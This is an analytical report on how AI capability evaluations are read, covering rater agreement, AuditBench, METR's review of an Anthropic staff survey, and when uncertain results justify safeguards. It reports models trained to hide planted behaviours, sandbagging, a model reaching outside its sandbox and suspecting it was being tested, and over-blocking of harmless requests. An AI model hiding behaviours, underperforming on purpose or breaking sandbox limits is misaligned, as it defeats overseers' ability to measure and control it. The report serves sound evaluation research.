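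The study used the intraclass correlation (ICC) to measure how much the psychiatrists agreed. The ICC is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. By a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' ICCs ranged from 0.087, for whether an answer made the AI's limits clear, to 0.295, for how well it reflected what the user had said. The ICCs for the two harm scales were 0.16 and 0.19.

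These figures overstate the disagreement. On average, a psychiatrist's score was only about half a point from the mean of the three. An ICC can be low because the raters differ a lot or because the answers hardly differ, and many of these answers got similar scores. One psychiatrist's average for severity of harm was 4.73 out of 5, which leaves little room to tell answers apart. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports an extreme case. Its four raters agreed most about the models whose behaviour never changed, but a similar agreement statistic was negative for those models because there was almost no variation. The typical gap between raters is therefore worth reporting alongside the ICC.

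Much of the psychiatrists' disagreement was systematic. On the scale for making the AI's limits clear, one of them gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that a second psychiatrist scored 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that answers earned high marks only if they reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

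Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts held coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, which better measurement can't reconcile. That seems too strong for this scale. A rubric could state whether an answer needs the reminder, and all three experts could apply that rule even if they disliked it. Whoever writes the rubric would then have to decide the question they disagree on.

The paper also describes its harm scales inconsistently. According to its methods section, 5 is the best score on every scale, but in its results, a high harm score means more harm. If the methods section is right, the psychiatrist it presents as the most worried about harm was the least worried, though the ICCs are the same either way.

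Agreement varies a lot with what the raters judge. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, raters sorted AI replies into stages by how far the model had recognised a user's delusions, and reached an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.82. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), pairs of experts rated 60 cases of emotional support from AI models. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 for how much a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 for how much it endorsed the user, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.64 for the second figure. Fifteen experts who rated simulated counselling sessions in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) had ICCs of 0.03 to 0.26. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), four AI judges also had low ICCs on safety and relevance, from 0.12 to 0.28.

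All of these studies concern mental health, so their figures may not carry over to biology or hacking. Experts might agree more about whether a laboratory protocol would work, because someone could test it, and less about whether it would help a terrorist group, because that depends on assumptions about the group.

Readers of AI evaluations often can't tell how well the graders agreed. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. He chose the papers by hand to cover known problems, so the share in the whole field could differ.

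### Do better tools help an investigator?

An investigator may have good evidence available and still miss the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an AI investigator. The team trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours included flattering users and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They are not capabilities, but the team had planted them and so knew the right answer in every case.

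The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The team ran 16 investigations of each model with each tool.

Three of the tools get the model to write something other than an ordinary reply. One has it continue a piece of raw text, another has it write the user's next message, and the third, "prefilling", forces its reply to begin with words the investigator chose. The team tested a basic version of each tool and an assisted version, in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results.

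| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three basic tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and one of the three assisted tools | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and records from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat with the model's internal states pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces good evidence when tested by itself but does not help the agent that uses it. One of several reasons they found is that the investigator often ignored its tools. It never used the basic text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. With this basic version, the investigator succeeded in only about 15% of runs on a group of behaviours that the assisted version reliably exposed.

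Some tools distracted the investigator. With Petri's records, it found models that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it found models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. When the investigator read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and many of its questions followed up ideas from Petri. Pushing a model towards honesty made it report faults it didn't have, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

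Investigators also misread good evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Only this last failure is purely an error of interpretation, because an investigator that ignores a tool or chases a false lead also collects less evidence. The assisted tools also changed the evidence, so the rise from 35% to 58% doesn't show how much it would help to improve interpretation alone.

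The scoring also gave full credit to an investigator that made nine false accusations and one correct guess, so the study doesn't measure false alarms. The assisted tools worked mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A more capable investigator might use the basic tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow.

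Two earlier exercises tested human investigators. In one, three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The other is more relevant to dangerous capability because some of its models were sandbagging, and investigators who could only send prompts and read the replies couldn't reliably identify them.

### What radiologists get wrong

Radiologists interpret noisy signals every day, and researchers can often find out later whether a patient was ill. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied radiologists at US veterans' hospitals who read chest X-rays for pneumonia. Patients were assigned to radiologists roughly at random, so large differences in how often the radiologists diagnosed pneumonia had to come from the radiologists themselves.

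Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. They would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in caution, so radiologists must have differed in skill as well. The study attributes 39% of the variation in diagnoses to skill. Less skilled radiologists diagnosed pneumonia more readily, which makes sense if they were less sure what they saw and considered a missed case worse than a false alarm.

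An evaluator who raises many alarms may likewise be compensating for weak skill. Telling that evaluator to use the same cut-off as everyone else would reduce false alarms but could cause more misses. In the study's simulations, improving radiologists' skill did more good than giving them all the same guideline.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had radiologists read X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The predictions didn't reliably make them more accurate, although information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, even though both judgements came from the same image. An evaluator who reads a transcript and then sees an AI judge's score for it could easily treat the score as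 independent evidence too.

Radiologists have advantages that evaluators lack. They see thousands of cases of the same few diseases, and they learn of some of their mistakes when a patient returns. Evaluators see a few new models a year and may never learn whether a model they cleared had the capability. A model might also hide what it can do, which has no real equivalent in an X-ray. The 39% figure therefore probably wouldn't hold for evaluators, but the two mistakes with AI predictions don't depend on anything specific to medicine.

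### One survey, two readings

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model already passed most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer rule the capability out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, whose key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

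That was the count after Anthropic followed up with five people. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) notes that three of them had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its original review of the section on automated research, METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

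The wording of the answers was a bigger problem. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 15 people who answered had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have got the same result, yet a 40% chance of such a capability would hardly support a claim of very low risk.

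The survey may also have steered people towards reassuring answers. Staff read in its first line that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people who had given worrying answers. Such conversations can clear up misunderstandings, but unless people who said "unlikely" are questioned too, they can only reduce the number of worrying answers. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

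METR also doubted that staff could judge this well, because in its own earlier trial, in 2025, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them about 19% slower.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model, and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. In Bayesian terms, METR gave the survey a likelihood ratio close to 1, but comparing only the two final conclusions would not reveal this disagreement about the evidence.

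In its reviews, METR rates the reasoning behind each claim separately from whether it agrees with the claim. In the review of automated research, METR found significant problems in the reasoning for three of the five main claims, but still agreed with two of those three. It was uncertain about the third claim, that ruling out full automation is enough to consider the risk low. Progress could still speed up dramatically if AI carried out all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

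The review wasn't fully independent because Anthropic could veto its publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. METR expected the company to correct its description of the missing answer.

Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, left even more to judgement. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, and its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between strong models. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that the company concedes some of his objections without changing its conclusions. He adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, could have requested an outside review but had not.

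#### Results without an explanation

Outsiders can check an interpretation only if the developer explains it, and in 2025 developers often didn't. OpenAI said its o3 model was on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests in the report, and OpenAI considered the fourth nearly too easy to be useful. But OpenAI didn't explain why these results put the model just below the threshold, or what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not dangerous in this area, and published six multiple-choice results with no human scores for comparison.

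Some of the scores also depended heavily on choices that a reader could easily overlook. When Google DeepMind recalculated its score on a test of AI research to allow for several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Anthropic reported that one of its models scored 0.21 on a set of research tasks, although outside testers had got 0.51 from the same model. The company said the two scores were not directly comparable.

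The developers' conclusion could be right even if they explained it poorly. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues fits the developers' view that high test scores can overstate practical help, but the developers didn't have that trial when they wrote their reports, so it can't have been their reason.

### Forecasting a test and what it means

Experts can misjudge how soon a model will pass a test, and judging what passing will mean is even harder. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected this to happen after 2030. Tests of OpenAI's o3 suggested that it had already happened by April 2025, within months of the survey.

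The experts also estimated how this would affect the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI reached that level on the test. Together, these answers imply that the risk had grown fivefold when most of the experts thought the change was at least five years away.

The forecast about timing proved wrong within months, but the forecast about risk may never be properly tested. If the risk were 1.5% a year, there would be an 86% chance of no such epidemic in ten years. At 0.3% a year, the chance would be 97%. Ten years without one would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 0.89, which is only weak evidence against the higher estimate. Forecasts of more frequent events, such as how many novices will complete a laboratory task, are much easier to check. Experts underestimated how soon high scores would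 come, but they overestimated how many novices would succeed in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

### Which aids to interpretation have researchers tested?

*AuditBench* provides some of the best evidence for assisted tools. The same AI agent was much better at finding planted behaviours in the same models with the assistance than without it. Nobody knows whether a person judging a hacking test would benefit as much.

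**Training.** The forecasting course that Satopää and colleagues analysed improved people's predictions, but it's less clear whether brief practice helps experts grade AI answers. Jafari and colleagues had no comparison group that skipped the 90-minute practice session, so the session may have helped a lot even though agreement remained poor.

Evaluators could also train readers on planted cases, but they would have to check the cases first. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of their investigator's transcripts and found that about a fifth had an unintended fault: the model carried on writing and made up the user's next message. They traced the fault to an error in their training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Without that check, a reader could have learned to recognise the fault instead of the hidden behaviour.

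**More readers.** If one rater has an ICC of *r*, the average of *k* similar raters has a reliability of

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

For the psychiatrists, the ICC across all eight scales was 0.269.

| Number of psychiatrists | Reliability of their average rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 11 | 0.80 |

A second reader therefore helps, but a lot of disagreement remains. In the counselling study, reliability likewise rose from 0.03–0.26 for one expert to 0.30–0.84 for an average of fifteen. Each session had only eight to ten raters, so the real averages were less reliable than the figures for fifteen. If raters disagree about what the scale means, their average may not reflect any rater's view.

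**Blinding and rubrics.** The psychiatrists didn't know which model had written an answer, which should have prevented favouritism. However, the study didn't compare them with raters who did know, or with raters who had no rubric. The high agreement in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* suggests that well-defined stages may help raters agree, though that study used different raters and an apparently easier judgement. To test a rubric properly, evaluators would have to randomly assign similar experts to grade the same transcripts with or without it.

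METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones after Anthropic revised its sabotage report. This shows that outside review can improve what a company writes, but not that the company's estimate of the risk became more accurate.

Other proposals are still only recommendations. METR wants staff surveys to have more respondents and neutral wording, and either to offer an answer such as "<1% chance" or to let people give any percentage. It also wants reports to say how much experience each respondent had with the model. In its sabotage review, METR argued that developers could still build tests that set an upper limit on what current models can do, and so depend less on surveys. Caban proposes that graders' agreement should reach at least 0.80 on a scale called Krippendorff's alpha before their scores can decide whether a company may release a model. The psychiatrists' best result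 on that scale was 0.21. A developer that adopted the rule would have to find clearer questions or better graders before using such ratings, but Caban hasn't tested whether this would improve decisions.

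## How confident should a report be, and when should an uncertain signal trigger action?

An evaluator's report should give the probability that a model has crossed a capability threshold and separately describe how good the evidence for that figure is. In the running example, a negative result lowers a 20% prior to about 5%. If the evaluators measured the test's sensitivity with only 20 runs on a positive control, the figure could reasonably be anywhere from 1% to 12%. With 200 runs and the same detection rate, the range would be about 4% to 7%. The best estimate is 5% in both cases, but further checks of the test are much less likely to change the estimate based on 200 runs.

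A report could express both like this:

> We think there is about a 5% chance that the model has this capability, with a plausible range of 1% to 12%. Our estimate was 20% before we ran one test, which was negative. The evidence is weak, because we measured the test's sensitivity with only 20 runs and did not check whether the model was deliberately underperforming. A positive result on a second, independent test would raise our estimate to about 13%.

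Developers often put the likelihood of harm and their confidence in the evidence on a single scale. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents. Readers can't tell from the word "low" how much of the change came from a higher estimate of harm, which calls for more safeguards, and how much came from less trust in the evidence, which calls for better tests.

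Verbal grades are also hard to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives reasons under four headings to think that severe hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely" overall. That inference is reasonable if the reasons are fairly independent, but nobody can check it without numbers.

A result can have a narrow confidence interval and still be weak evidence. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to isolate the model), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. With so many scenarios, the margin of error from chance on the 3.1% figure is less than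 one percentage point. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Running more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't remove that doubt.

### What four common phrases assert

| Phrase | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | The model did the task at least once, without cheating, in the tested setup | How often it succeeds, and whether it would help a real attacker |
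| Bounded above | The model's success rate in that setup is below a stated figure, at a stated level of confidence | Whether better elicitation would raise the rate |
| Not detected | The evaluators saw no positive result | Whether the test could have detected the capability |
| Cannot rule out | The evidence falls short of the evaluators' standard for calling the capability absent | How likely the capability is |

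Evaluators can sometimes use several of these phrases for the same result. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, they can say that they did not detect the capability and that the success rate is bounded above by about 3%. If their threshold is a 1% success rate, they also cannot rule out that the model exceeds it.

Readers can easily misread "cannot rule out the capability" as "the model probably has it". The phrase could describe a 2% chance, a 90% chance, or a model that nobody has tested. Evaluators who use it should add a probability and describe the result that would have let them rule the capability out.

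"Demonstrated" and "bounded above" apply only to the tested setup. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results show much beyond the settings where a model was tested.

### What should a report disclose?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capability, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Its checklist covers the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's results, comparison with people, and interpretation. These are some of the items that bear most directly on confidence.

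| What STREAM asks for | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Results that would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability | Whether the test could have changed the conclusion |
| Any comparison of the AI grader with human or other automated graders | How far to trust the scores |
| The safeguards active during testing | Whether refusals could have lowered the score |
| The number of runs and a measure of uncertainty | How much of the result could be chance |
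| Findings that would falsify the conclusion, and whether the developer registered them in advance | Whether the developer could have moved the standard after seeing the results |
| The time allowed for interpretation before release | Whether anyone had time to investigate odd results |
| Notable disagreements about interpretation | Whether experts who saw the same results drew other conclusions |

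McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave out details that could help an attacker, show those details to an independent body such as AISI, and publish a statement from that body.

STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer could satisfy the whole checklist while describing a test so easy that every recent model passes it, though readers could then see the problem. The checklist also addresses the complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety.

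In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks evaluators to state the claim a test is designed to check and to share their evidence that the result is valid. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support.

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety evaluations. They concern a model's propensity to cause harm, but much of the advice also applies to capability tests. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic's three priorities are to define the measure before testing, validate AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that results can change when the answer options are reordered or when multiple-choice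 questions are made open-ended.

Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

It also recommends testing whole conversations, because users can extract harmful information gradually. Business Standard describes a method in which a second AI model plays the user, and the tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. Longer conversations are more likely to fail under this rule. A model with an independent 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn would fail about 10% of five-turn conversations and 33% of twenty-turn ones, so the report needs to give the number of turns.

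A developer could follow all of this advice and still not know how probable a capability must be to justify adding safeguards. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The action rule

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to add a safeguard to a model that has a dangerous capability with probability *p*. If the model lacks the capability, adding the safeguard is a false alarm, which costs *F*. If the model has the capability, leaving the safeguard out is a miss, which costs *M*. The expected costs are

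acting: (1 − p) × F

not acting: p × M

Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. If *L* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, or M/F, this simplifies to

act when p > 1/(1 + L)

In the running example, the probability is 41% after a positive result and 5% after a negative one.

| L | Act if the probability exceeds | After a positive result | After a negative result |
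|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Don't act | Don't act |
| 4 | 20% | Act | Don't act |
| 100 | 1% | Act | Act |

When L is 4, whether the developer should act depends on the test result, but when L is 100, the developer should act whatever the result.

M and F both depend on the safeguard. M includes only the harm that the safeguard would prevent, and F includes the delay, expense and lost usefulness it would cause. The same evidence can therefore justify one safeguard but not another. If L is 100 for extra monitoring and 4 for withholding the model from the public, a 5% probability justifies the monitoring but not the withholding.

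When L is 100, the cut-off is 0.99%, but several negative results could still change the decision. Two independent negative results would lower the probability to 1.1%, slightly above the cut-off, and a third would lower it to 0.2%. But the tests must be very nearly independent. If just over 1% of models with the capability would defeat all three tests in the same way, for instance by recognising them and deliberately underperforming, three negative results would not be enough.

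A single, more sensitive test could also be enough. With 70% specificity, its sensitivity would have to exceed 97.2%. Evaluators would need 106 runs on positive controls without a miss to establish this with 95% confidence.

### When is another test worth its cost?

Another test is worth running if it could change the decision and its expected saving is greater than its cost. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 4 (L = 4). At a 20% prior, the expected cost without the test is 0.80 per model, whether or not the developer acts. Following the signal would produce 24 false alarms and 3 misses per 100 models, for a total cost of 24 + 3 × 4 = 36, or 0.36 per model. The test therefore saves 0.44 per model and is worth running if it costs less than 44% as much as a false alarm.

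The value of a further independent test of the same quality depends on what the evaluators already know.

| Situation | Best decision now | Could one more test change it? | Value of that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 4, no result yet (20%) | Either | Yes | 0.44 |
| L = 4, after a positive result (41%) | Act | Yes, a negative result would give 13% | 0.16 |
| L = 4, after a negative result (5%) | Don't act | No, a positive result would give only 13% | 0 |
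| L = 100, no result yet (20%) | Act | No, a negative result would still give 5% | 0 |

A series of tests can be worthwhile even if the first test alone would not be. With L at 100, a developer could keep its safeguards on while it runs up to three independent tests, stop at the first positive result, and remove the safeguards only after three negatives. This would save about 0.21 per model and take two tests on average, so it would be worthwhile if each test cost less than about a tenth as much as a false alarm. The calculation ignores the cost of keeping the safeguards on during testing, which could be large if the tests take months.

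### How developers classify uncertain models

OpenAI has rated models High as a precaution, without concluding that they had the capability. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and in September it rated the model Critical. The August claim was much weaker, but it could have justified the same safeguards if L was large enough.

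By November, OpenAI was rating new models separately in each area. thezvi quotes its ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra is High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has separate biology evaluations for the High and Critical levels. Separate tests are sensible because a test of whether a model can help a novice may be a poor measure of more advanced abilities.

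The same rating can lead to different decisions about access. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, to vetted customers. Two weeks later, it put the two GPT-6.2 models, which have comparable capabilities, on general sale, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to those models, so the decision depended on both their capability and how well the safeguards would work.

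Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Reporting the two thresholds separately is more informative than giving one rating for biological risk, but a reader still can't tell whether "some uncertainty" means a 5% chance of CB-2 or a 30% chance.

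Anthropic also decided that the newer Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise in which people used the model on difficult scientific projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have triggered the threshold. STREAM's item on results that "rule in" a capability would require Anthropic to specify this. Otherwise, if each new model scores slightly higher than the last, the developer can always conclude that the increase was too small to matter.

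Google's documentation for its Gemini models reports content safety and advanced capabilities separately, according to Business Standard. Google combines automated tests with manual attempts by specialist teams to get past the models' safeguards.

#### Two findings about one threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it believed the model had not met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, the company declared in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's overall progress.

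thezvi thinks that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 itself as meeting the threshold. He cites a METR estimate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When METR refitted its analysis 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. If we treat that as a 32% probability, the action rule recommends acting whenever a miss would cost more than about 2.1 times as much as a false alarm.

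The 32% figure is only a rough guide. It leaves out any systematic error in METR's method, and the estimate was for a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two models reasonably close in capability. But a best estimate below 2 is a poor reason not to act if a miss would be much worse than a false alarm.

### The dispute over precaution

Precaution also hinders legitimate users. Anthropic's Fable models block many biology and cybersecurity requests, including some harmless ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 later made about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust. If that is correct, much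 of the earlier blocking inconvenienced users without making anyone safer.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. If a developer withheld such a model from everyone because of a false alarm, some of these flaws would stay unfixed for longer. Developers can reduce these harms without removing the safeguards altogether. When Fable blocks a request in biology or cybersecurity, an older Claude model answers instead, and vetted organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

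Some critics want stronger evidence before anyone acts. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* applies this standard to a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. The article argues that we can infer little about an outcome's probability from its severity, and that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against human extinction.

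Its model for good practice is the Manhattan Project. In 1942, physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it could not, and tested the bomb three years later. But this example also supports precaution, because the physicists investigated the danger before going ahead, without waiting for proof that it was real. They also had a physical theory that could rule out the danger, and AI evaluators have no comparable theory.

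Waiting for proof can mean acting too late. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that it has sometimes identified a significant acceleration in its own development only after it had happened. Some decisions are also hard to reverse. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall every copy.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* takes a position between these views. It concludes that existing evaluations don't provide strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating its stronger AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. Epoch AI considers the danger plausible and thinks harder evaluations may be necessary to reduce the uncertainty. These conclusions are consistent because a danger can be likely enough to justify a safeguard even when the evidence for it is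 weak.

### What if nobody knows L or the prior?

The action rule depends on the harm a catastrophe would cause and the prior probability of a new capability, and nobody can measure either very well. We can test how much this matters by trying a wide range of values, as the table does for the signal from the running example.

| Prior | Don't act after either result if L is below | Follow the signal if L is between | Act after either result if L is above |
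|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35 | 35 and 462 | 462 |
| 5% | 6.7 | 6.7 and 89 | 89 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.4 and 19 | 19 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.35 and 4.7 | 4.7 |

Rough ranges are often enough after a positive result. People whose prior is at least 5% and who think L is at least 7 should all act, even if they disagree about whether the prior is 5% or 50%, or whether L is 7 or 1,000. They are more likely to disagree about what to do after a negative result. If L is 50, for example, someone with a 20% prior should still act, but someone with a 5% prior should not.

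Uncertainty about L usually favours caution. If a developer thinks L is equally likely to be 4 or 100, and a false alarm would do the same harm in both cases, it should use the average, 52. The cut-off is then 1.9%, much closer to the cut-off for 100 than for 4.

This also makes the rule easy to abuse. Someone can include a small chance of human extinction, get a very large L, and conclude that the developer should act on any evidence at all. Often the mistake is using the full harm of the catastrophe as M. Suppose a catastrophe would be a million times as harmful as a false alarm, and that adding the safeguard to a model with the capability would lower the chance of that catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. L would then be 100, not a million. The 0.01 is also a guess, but people can at least argue about it and look for evidence.

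If the rule leads to different decisions across the plausible range, evaluators can look for a test that would settle the disagreement. Suppose L is 10, so the cut-off is about 9%. After one negative result, an evaluator who started at 20% is at 5% and would not act, while one who started at 50% is at 18% and would. A second independent negative result would lower the higher estimate to about 4%, and both evaluators would then agree that the safeguard isn't justified.
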